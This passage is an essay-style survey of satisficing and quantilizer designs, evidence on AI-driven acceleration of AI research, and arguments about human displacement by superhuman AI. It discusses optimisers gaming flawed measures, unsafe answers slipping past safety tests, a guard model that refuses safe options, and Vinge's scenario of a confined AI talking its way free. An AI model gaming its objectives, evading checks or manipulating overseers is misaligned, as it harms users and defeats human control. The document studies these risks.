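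Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, proved a more general result about machines that maximise a fixed measure of outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable machine does worse than one that acts at random, unless its designer gives it an impractical amount of information about what people want. A robot that moves at random just falls over, whereas a superintelligent robot with the wrong goal might rearrange the world. The proof assumes that pursuing an arbitrary goal very competently nearly always ends badly, which is more plausible for a machine able to change the world than for a program with a narrow task.

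Marklund and colleagues also proved that limiting the machine's capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) agrees that a limit is necessary, but argues that nobody can tell in advance where a measure will break down. In the example above, finding the best number of draws required knowing the true quality of every answer, and a designer who knew that wouldn't need the flawed measure.

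### Armstrong's objection

A satisficer that can rewrite its own code might turn itself into a maximiser. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong considered a machine that stops once its expected number of paperclips reaches nine. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid becoming a maximiser, which is an easy way to reach the target because a maximiser always expects at least as many paperclips as a satisficer in the same position.

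A commenter called BruceyB gave the example of a game show in which a contestant who loses a coin toss gets 8 paperclips, and one who wins is offered 9 but gets 10 by refusing them. A satisficer with a target of 9 would accept the 9, so before the toss it expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below its target. A maximiser would refuse the 9 to get 10, so it expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. The satisficer can therefore meet its target by rewriting itself as a maximiser.

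One reply is to cap the machine's goal, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing. The game is then worth 8.5 either way, so the machine gains nothing by rewriting itself. It would also turn down absurd gambles. One chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of getting 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10, enough for Armstrong's satisficer, but it is worth almost nothing if only nine paperclips count. However, this machine is still a maximiser, and it might go to extreme lengths to become slightly more certain that it has nine paperclips, for instance by counting them for ever.

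The title of Armstrong's post is a little too strong, since a satisficer that already expects to meet its target has no reason to change. But neither the definition of a satisficer nor Simon's search rule excludes building a maximiser when that is one of several ways to meet the target.

### Picking at random from the best ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor proposed a way to fill the gap while she was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her design, the quantilizer, which she presented at a workshop in 2016. It works as follows:

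1. Start with a list of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and the probability D(a) of each.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the best ones, up to a total ordinary probability of q.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its ordinary probability.

The satisficer that accepts any answer scoring at least 0.6 is a quantilizer with q = 0.51, because answers A and C together make up 51 per cent of the model's output.

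The guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. A quantilizer picks each action it keeps with probability D(a)/q and never picks the others, so its probability Q(a) of taking any action is at most D(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm an action does that the utility function leaves out, and suppose this is never negative. Then

expected harm = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × ordinary expected harm.

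With q = 0.1 and an ordinary risk of 1 in 10,000, the machine's risk is at most 1 in 1,000. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful. The risk is that high only if every harmful action is among the top tenth.

*When to use quantilization* explains why no other rule does better under the same restriction. If no action may become more than ten times as likely as usual, a machine gets the most expected utility by making the best actions exactly ten times as likely and dropping the rest.

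MIRI also replies to Armstrong that building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people would build one once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would build one at most once in 100,000.

### Where the guarantee fails

The strength of the bound depends on how safe the ordinary behaviour is. If one ordinary action in 10,000 causes a catastrophe, the bound for a quantilizer with q = 0.0001 is 1, so it might choose that action every time. Even a risk of 1 in 1,000 may be far too high if the harm is human extinction.

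The quantilizer's guarantee also requires that hidden benefits not mask hidden harms. Suppose nine-tenths of ordinary actions each do 100 units of good that the utility function misses, and the other tenth each do 900 units of harm. On average these cancel out. But if the harmful tenth ranks highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses only harmful actions. Carey showed that if there is no limit on the hidden benefits, the quantilizer has no guarantee at all, while imitating people still has one.

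Repeated choices are another problem. At the limit of 1 in 1,000 per choice, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 independent choices is 63 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for ordinary behaviour. The difference can be much larger when a disaster requires a sequence of steps. If it requires five particular steps in a row, and people take each with probability 0.1, they complete the sequence once in 100,000 times. If each step is also the top tenth of the options at that point, a quantilizer that chooses step by step completes it every time.

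Choosing a whole plan at once avoids this, because the 1/q bound then applies to the whole plan, so the chance of the five-step disaster is at most 1 in 10,000. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to decisions with many steps and gives an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple video games, using between 380 and 3,835 recorded human games for each. In one, a jumping robot was supposed to move forward, but its measured score rewarded leaning forward. A program that maximised this score made the robot lean over and fall. In all three games, the quantilizers did better than the maximisers by the true score. However, a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only in the robot game, by copying the top 1 per cent of games. In the other two, quantilizers did somewhat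 worse than imitation.

### Aiming for a range

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, works on agents that aim for an acceptable range of results. He and three other researchers developed an algorithm for this in 2024. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a shopping trip. The agent has to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each, so it would fail if it bought none or a thousand.

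The agent first works out which average results it can still reach from each situation. It then picks any action it likes. If that action would take the average out of range, the agent sometimes takes another action that moves the average in the opposite direction. For example, if it needs an average of 9 paperclips, and its preferred action makes 12 while another makes 4, it takes the preferred action with probability 5/8, since 5/8 × 12 + 3/8 × 4 = 9.

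In that case the agent never makes nine paperclips. The guarantee covers only the average, so Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions with less variable results. They also suggest using the agent's freedom of choice to make it safer, for example by having it avoid situations that would let it throw its surroundings into disorder, or stay close to what people usually do. They advise against maximising any of these safety measures, since that could bring back the original problem.

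The upper limit partly answers Armstrong, because an agent that needs nine paperclips would miss its target by becoming a paperclip maximiser. The algorithm is still far from practical use. It assumes a finite world with known probabilities in which no situation recurs, and its computing time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations.

### Minimum standards for language models

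*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea to language models by maximising one quality of an answer and requiring only a minimum level of the others. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step the paper's method, SITAlign, takes the ten most likely tokens and estimates how helpful and how harmless the finished answer would be if each were chosen. It then raises the probability of the tokens expected to lead to more helpful answers, while giving harmlessness enough weight to meet its minimum.

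To choose the minimum, the researchers used a separate model that scores harmlessness from −36 to 0. They set it at −12 because GPT-4 judged more than 90 per cent of the answers scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. SITAlign then scored 22.3 per cent higher on helpfulness than a leading method that maximises a weighted mixture of both qualities, though that method's answers were more harmless. Helpfulness was measured by how often GPT-4 rated a method's answers at least as good as a baseline's.

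SITAlign satisfices on harmlessness but still maximises helpfulness, and the paper leaves open whether this prevents over-optimisation. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, find that a simpler design does not prevent it. That design draws N answers, discards those that fail a learned safety test and returns the highest-scoring answer left. If 1 per cent of answers are unsafe but pass the test and outscore every safe answer, the design returns an unsafe answer at least 63 per cent of the time with 100 draws and 99 per cent with 500. A more accurate test lowers these percentages, but drawing more answers can raise them again.

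Wachi and colleagues show that staying close to the usual mix of passing answers limits the damage, however many answers the machine draws. Quantilizing is one way to do this. If 1 per cent of passing answers are unsafe, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 returns an unsafe one at most 10 per cent of the time. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty from an answer's score when the scoring model's estimate is uncertain. In the three-answer example, a penalty of 0.1 for the rare answer C would reduce its score to 0.54 and leave A with the highest score.

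Standards can also be too high for any option to meet. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) found that a learning program with too high a standard never settles on an action. The economist Reinhard Selten had proposed lowering one goal's standard at a time, starting with a goal chosen in advance. In *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) built this method into a small language model that approves or rejects the actions of other AI agents. Each goal also has a floor, and if every option falls below at least one floor, the model refuses them all.

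The model refused all 80 sets of options in which every choice was destructive, but so did a version without Selten's scheme that had "none of these" as an extra option. The full design got 83 per cent of 352 security tests right, against 78 per cent for a version that was given the same standards in its prompt. On a separate set of 200 questions it did worse, with 81.5 per cent against 85.5. It was also overcautious, refusing to choose in 29 per cent of one group of tests where a safe option was available.

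### Competing with maximisers

Lowering q improves a quantilizer's results but takes more computing time and weakens the guarantee. The table assumes that the quality of ordinary actions follows a bell curve and the ordinary risk is 1 in 10,000. It gives quality in standard deviations above the ordinary average.

| q | Average draws needed | Average quality | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
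| 0.1 | 10 | 1.8 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2.7 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 4.0 | no guarantee |

Each row requires ten times as much computation as the one before and allows ten times the risk, for a smaller gain in quality. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that developers would probably do better to train a bigger model for longer. A commenter there suggests reducing the computation by training a second model on the selected answers so that it produces similar ones directly.

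Satisficing works as well as optimizing when any success will do, as when a program searches for a proof that Lean will accept. But a chess program that settles for a good move will lose to one that keeps looking for a better move.

These designs struggle most with work that people can't do at all, which is much of the reason for wanting superhuman AI. If only one human plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantilizer would need a q of about one in a billion to find it reliably, and its guarantee would be worthless. A quantilizer would never choose a plan that no person could think of, because that plan has zero probability in the distribution of human plans it samples from.

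Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes a different kind of restraint: training AIs to prefer a modest, certain reward to a small chance of a huge one. People could then pay a misaligned AI not to rebel, and the AI could still do its ordinary work just as well.

Safer machines may also lose customers if buyers rely on the same flawed measure as the maximiser. In the three-answer example, the satisficer with a standard of 0.6 has an average measured score of 0.621, while the program that draws 100 answers gets 0.637. A buyer comparing these scores would choose the maximiser, although the true quality of its answers is only about half that of the satisficer's.

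## Whether AI progress can keep accelerating, objections and measurements from 2011 to 2026

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves wrote in MIT's *Technology Review* that a "complexity brake" would hold back the singularity. They argued that the deeper scientists get into a system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step. Kurzweil replied that the brain is simpler than it looks, because the part of the genome that specifies it compresses to about 25 million bytes. This reply is weak because a short specification can still take a very long time to find. But Allen and Greaves had no figure for how fast the difficulty was growing.

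In a fuller objection, the philosopher David Thorstad grants that machines may come close to human intelligence, but doubts that they would then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude beyond it. In one model from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim like this starts out improbable and needs stronger evidence than a fast trend today. In 1960 three scientists fitted a curve of the same kind to world population, and it reached infinity in November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade, and the world now has a little over 8 billion people.

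### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and those that remain are shrewder and live in deeper water. In the 1950s, American drug companies won approval for more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research, after inflation, but by the 2000s the figure was less than one. Thorstad expects machines to have the same trouble, because the remaining discoveries will be just as hard for them to reach.

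His example closest to AI is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of the research behind it fell by a factor of 18, so the industry kept up the pace only by doing far more research.

The same figures suggest a reply. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over those years, while research effort doubled only a little more than four times, so each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings of transistor counts. The extra effort came from companies hiring more people. If the chips had done the research themselves, a 15 per cent increase in research with each doubling of transistor counts would have been enough to make up for the 18-fold fall in productivity, because 21 such increases would have multiplied the amount of research by about 19.

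Progress slows only if research productivity falls faster than the supply of research grows, and an AI that improves AI adds to that supply. Thorstad notes that many arguments for the singularity already allow for diminishing productivity. The two sides disagree about whether productivity will fall that fast.

He also objects to Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person. The comparison is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

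### Bottlenecks, atoms and scales

The slowest necessary part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. If machines did nine-tenths of the work of AI research instantly and the last tenth took as long as before, research would go only ten times as fast. Thorstad expects at least one such bottleneck to remain, particularly in hardware, which depends on mines, factories and power stations.

That is a good argument against infinite growth, but a tenfold speedup would still mean a decade of progress every year. A bottleneck prevents superhuman AI only if it takes effect before machines reach that level, and Thorstad does not estimate when it would.

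Physical limits raise a similar question of timing. The best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more densely tends to make chips overheat. These limits apply much less to software, so more recent arguments for an explosion concentrate on it.

Thorstad's last objection is that performance improves much more slowly than computing power grows. He cites a 2022 survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. In each field, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. A leading chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent, which few people would accept.

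A straight line on one scale may be an exponential curve on another. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises in a straight line while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size like those of a thermometer, so talk of "exponential" progress or a "big leap" has no firm meaning. Hutter had made a similar point with his chess program.

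The most relevant scale for a feedback loop is how much useful AI research a machine can do, which neither transistor counts nor Elo ratings measure.

### Organisations and limited minds

Farrell and Shalizi object to the idea that AI offers any escape from human limits. They extend Simon's view of organisations to markets. A baker who sees the price of flour go up can use less of it without knowing that a harvest has failed on another continent. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that the singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, and that AI is a further stage of that long and messy change.

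*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to earlier inventions such as writing, which let people use what others have learned. On this view, a language model pools the knowledge of many people, each with a limited mind. People still have to decide what to ask it and what to do with the answer, and their time and attention remain limited.

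The economist Sinclair Davidson also starts from Simon but stresses the gain, arguing in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (2024) that AI can change the economy by reducing bounded rationality. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Simon thought firms loosened the limits on individuals, and AI that can read 10,000 contracts overnight also loosens the limits on a manager.

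The two positions differ on whether AI can go beyond what people already know. A model that only passed on what people had written should get stuck where people are stuck. The mathematics of 2026, particularly the new construction in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, is strong evidence that AI does more than pass on what people have written.

A more modest version of Farrell and Shalizi's argument still holds. AI companies are also organisations, in which people and large numbers of AI agents have to coordinate and share a limited stock of computers. Simon's work gives no reason to think that such an organisation must speed up forever, or that it can't speed up a great deal. How much it speeds up depends on the returns to its research.

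### Returns to software research

Economists summarise the returns to software research as r, the number of times software performance doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Performance has doubled when a program gets the same results with half as much computing.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips do more research, so if performance doubles, research goes twice as fast. The feedback then works as follows:

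1. Total research doubles, which makes software 2ʳ times as good.
2. Research now goes 2ʳ times as fast.
3. The next doubling requires twice as much research as the last one did.
4. It therefore takes 2 ÷ 2ʳ, or 2^(1−r), times as long.

If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the one before. In the table the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | First three doublings of research (months) | Time for ten doublings | Software gain by then |
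|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 12, 9.1, 6.9 | 3.9 years | 16,384 times |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | 1,024 times |
| 0.7 | 12, 14.8, 18.2 | 30 years | 128 times |

With r at 1.4, infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over four years, so something else would have to stop the process. In the earlier growth equation, k equals 2 − 1/r, which is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. Ideas get harder to find in every row of the table, because each doubling requires twice as much research. Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find is therefore compatible with an explosion if r is high enough.

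Unlike k, r can be estimated from past research by comparing the growth of effort in a field with the growth of performance. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, did this in 2024 and got about 1.4 for image recognition and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew on that work in a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, and concluded that feedback from software alone could well overcome diminishing returns. In a follow-up, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten.

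The range includes both slowing and runaway growth. All the data also come from human researchers, whose computers were getting faster as they worked, so some of the progress credited to their ideas may be due to the extra computing power.

### When experiments need computers

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. A company could run a million artificial researchers and still have to wait for the computers needed to test their ideas.

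Suppose researchers' work and computing for experiments matter equally, so doubling only one multiplies research output by √2. If r is 1.4 and the stock of chips is fixed, a doubling of total research still makes software 2^1.4 times as good. But research then goes only 2^0.7 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 2 ÷ 2^0.7 = 1.23 times as long. The doublings take 12, 14.8 and 18.2 months, as in the bottom row of the table, so scarce computing can turn an explosion into a slowdown even if ideas are no harder to find.

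Believers in a software explosion reply that better software also lets experiments run on fewer chips. If a test that used to take 1,000 chips now takes 500, the same stock of chips can run twice as many tests. If this held for every experiment, the full value of 1.4 would apply again. It holds for tests on small models, but not for ideas that can be tested only on the largest models, because those models grow as fast as companies can afford.

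In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used a decade of data on four AI companies to estimate how easily researchers and computing power can substitute for each other. Substitution was easy in one analysis but almost impossible in another that accounted for the growing size of the most advanced models. With so few companies in the data, the answer depends on which analysis is used.

### Faster tasks

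By 2026, AI was doing enough of the work of AI development for people to measure its effect directly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that the company's systems can't yet design and build their own successors, but that this could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

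What is eight times as much code worth? Thomas Kwa worked out an answer in July 2026 for METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Researchers also read, plan and interpret results, and when code gets cheap they shift their time. Let g be how much AI speeds up an hour of coding, U the researcher's overall gain, β the share of time that coding used to take, and σ how easily extra code can stand in for other work. Then

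U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

and the increase in code is g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1). Setting that increase to 8, and supposing that coding used to take a third of a researcher's time, gives the following.

| σ | Speed-up in coding, g | Overall gain, U |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

At σ = 1 the formula becomes U = g^β. Nobody knows σ, but its value makes very little difference here. An eightfold increase in code makes the researcher about twice as productive, provided the extra lines are as good as the old ones.

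Asking people how much faster they work is less reliable. In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer. In February 2026, METR reported that it had trouble repeating the trial with newer tools because developers avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without AI. One compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. In May, METR judged that Anthropic's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

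The time AI saves can also overstate the value it adds. For a survey of 349 technical workers, METR gave the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. Building it by hand might have taken days, but the researcher wouldn't have bothered without AI, so the time saved exaggerates what the dashboard is worth. Earlier in 2026, Benjamin Todd allowed for such effects in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, where a self-reported fourfold speed-up becomes a gain in labour of about 1.6 times.

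### From faster tasks to faster progress

Even a real gain in research labour leads to a smaller gain in model progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) attributes this progress to more training compute and better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and only methods speed up, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better methods, achieving that threefold speedup from labour alone requires 3² = 9 times as much labour.

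Cotra allows for other assumptions and arrives at a speedup of four to nine times. She raises this to about ten to account for the easy ideas that a faster company has already used up. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day outside the company. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would get in one another's way.

By the same arithmetic, the twofold gain in labour from Kwa's result would speed up the search for methods by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, and overall progress by a factor of (1 + 1.41)/2, or about 1.2. On these assumptions, help with coding alone could not have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic.

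### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees to measure how fast the company's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number.

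| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR itself put the figure at "around twice" and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the present acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but that they saw "signs of life".

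Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. This bears directly on Thorstad's argument and the one about scarce computing, but Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks.

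Anthropic's own figures were similar. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares two versions of an August report. The public version put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two, with the caveat that the true figure might be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, thinks Anthropic had crossed it by November.

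The finding surprised some well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Kwa's coding gain would produce about that much. If METR is right, AI must be helping with much more than code, or other causes matter more than METR thinks.

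### Other explanations for the faster pace

The estimate of 1.4 for all developers is the most important qualification. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores, which would make part of its recent rise only apparent, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If 1.4 replaces 2, Cotra's calculation requires methods to improve 1.8 times as fast and labour to rise about threefold, far below the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report.

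The released models alone are also consistent with a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos and the same rate of progress before and after it. Mowshowitz accepts that this reading was once reasonable, but thinks the unreleased models that METR examined rule it out. Those models make a steady trend less likely, but they are few and come from one company.

Progress could also have sped up for a reason unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four capability measures in data from 2023 onwards. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. People invented the reasoning technique, and it accounts for an acceleration that began well before AI agents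 did much research.

The faster trend may not last. METR also measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that this length has recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produces reasoning models. A company that raises reinforcement learning's share of its computing from 1 to 50 per cent devotes 50 times as much computing to it, even if the total stays the same. It can't do that twice, so the article predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. However, METR's baseline already included reasoning models, so this explains the acceleration of 2024 better than that of 2026.

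All these figures depend on benchmarks. In Lewis's view, a ratio such as 1.9 means little if a point at the top of the index stands for more or less than a point lower down. Anthropic's best models now get nearly everything right on many tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Well-specified tasks also leave out part of the work. According to METR's *Notes*, when code from recent AI agents passes the automatic tests, maintainers of software projects would still reject about half of it.

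In one public contest, participants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as little time as possible, which gives a measure of progress that doesn't rely on benchmark scores. According to The Decoder, 82 successive improvements made the training 33 times as fast, and each further one per cent improvement took people about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. When METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, the models made only small contributions. Stronger models have come out since, so the result is better evidence of what AI models could do in spring 2026 than of what they could do at the end of that year.

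### Forecasts

METR's result isn't enough to determine r. In the table of doublings, AI does all the research, while at Anthropic people still direct it. Automating part of the work speeds up a company's research at first, whether r is 1.4 or 0.7. The two cases would differ only later, when the doublings would get shorter if r were 1.4 and longer if it were 0.7.

Cotra takes the persistence of the faster pace as a sign that the acceleration is compounding. Ideas are now running out faster too, so the gain from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the pace. If the acceleration keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz draws much the same conclusion about full self-improvement, but adds that the estimates could be wrong or an unforeseen bottleneck could appear. He also cites Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which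 Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

The best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in early 2027 and superintelligent around the end of that year. Mowshowitz says the pace METR measured is several months ahead of the scenario. But in February 2026, Kwa simplified a later AI Futures Project model to eight parameters and estimated that 99 per cent of AI research would be automated by about 2032. In October 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, set the company a goal of building a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

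Most of these dates are for machines taking over AI research. Superhuman AI might follow within months if r is well above 1 and experiments need less computing power as software improves. If the supply of computing power limits progress, it could take many years.

Companies could also choose to slow down, which Chalmers would have counted as a defeater. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that on 12 September, while METR's staff were still working at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

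## Whether advocates of superhuman AI neglect the displacement of people, 1960 to 2026

Amodei runs a company that is trying to build superhuman AI, yet he has written at length about how it could go wrong. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticises in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), has chapters on AI with the wrong goals, misuse, the concentration of power and the disruption of work. It would be unfair to accuse him of ignoring displacement. The more serious charge against advocates of superhuman AI is that their argument lacks a step:

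1. Superhuman AI could bring enormous benefits, such as cures for most diseases.
2. People will enjoy those benefits only if they keep control of the machines or a share of what the machines produce.
3. Advocates seldom give reasons to expect that people will keep either.
4. So they have not shown that superhuman AI is worth building.

Owning a share of something is less secure than controlling it. A railway shareholder can live well without knowing anything about trains, but only as long as a court would make the railway pay the dividend.

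Suppose an ordinary year of life is worth 1. With superhuman AI, a year is worth 2 to people who keep control or a share, and 0.5 to people who lose both. Building the AI is then better than not building it only if the chance of keeping control or a share is above one in three, because ⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × 0.5 = 1. If losing both means death, the chance has to be above one in two. An advocate who describes only the good years leaves out this chance, which determines whether building the AI is worthwhile.

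Advocates can answer the charge that they neglect the displacement of people by arguing that people will keep control or a share. They can also say openly that they would accept the loss.

### Good's docile machine and Vinge's prisoner

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that machines designing better machines might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race". He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. In his 1962 paper, he expected the machines to cause unemployment and, once they had eliminated disease, overpopulation, but he hoped that "properly 'motivated'" machines would suggest remedies. He ultimately wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations. He imagined that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines might meet at a summit conference and decide to join together.

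His 1965 paper added the condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it. According to Gizmodo, people who quote the passage almost always drop this condition, along with the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. The condition is close to circular, because a machine's advice on how to control it is useful only if the machine is already honest. A machine with its own aims would have a reason to give bad advice.

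Good later changed his mind. In autobiographical notes from 1998, which James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013), he suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction", because international competition would make a machine takeover impossible to prevent. Every version of his argument had depended on people being able to keep the machine under control, but he never gave much reason to think they could.

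Vinge's 1993 NASA paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicts that the human era will end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrives. Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his own idea, since a superhumanly intelligent machine would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits. He considered human extinction possible and thought there might be worse outcomes, which he illustrated with the ways people treat animals.

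He also doubted that anyone could keep such a machine confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. During a ten-minute meeting of the masters, the prisoner would have 19 years to devise helpful advice that would also set him free. He thought building strict rules into the machine would work no better, because the rules would make it less capable and competitors would prefer the more dangerous machines without them.

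Vinge's best hope was that people would enhance their own intelligence and become their own successors. One of his reviewers pointed out that this could create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge conceded that a machine designed from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human descended from fighting animals.

Vinge can't fairly be accused of neglecting the displacement of people. He went on regardless because he thought nobody could prevent the singularity, even if every government were in deadly fear of it. In his view, a country that banned the research would only ensure that another got there first. This is a good argument against a ban in one country, but a much weaker one against an agreement between the few countries able to do the work, which Vinge did not examine.

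### Merging with machines or making way for them

Kurzweil expects people to avoid displacement by becoming part of the machines. Hutter gives a reason to think that merging would only postpone the problem. A biological brain has a fixed capacity, so only the artificial part of an enhanced mind can keep growing, and the biological part eventually becomes superfluous. If the intelligence explosion spread outwards and turned more and more matter into computers, people who stayed out of it would compete with it for resources, lose, and eventually have nowhere left to go. If it used only a fixed amount of matter, they might survive but stop understanding what was happening.

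Kurzweil acknowledged the danger. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quotes him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through" the new technologies, including genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Kurzweil regarded this as optimistic. By comparison, Joy recalls that physicists preparing the first atomic test in 1945 worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere, and went ahead after a calculation put the chance at three in a million.

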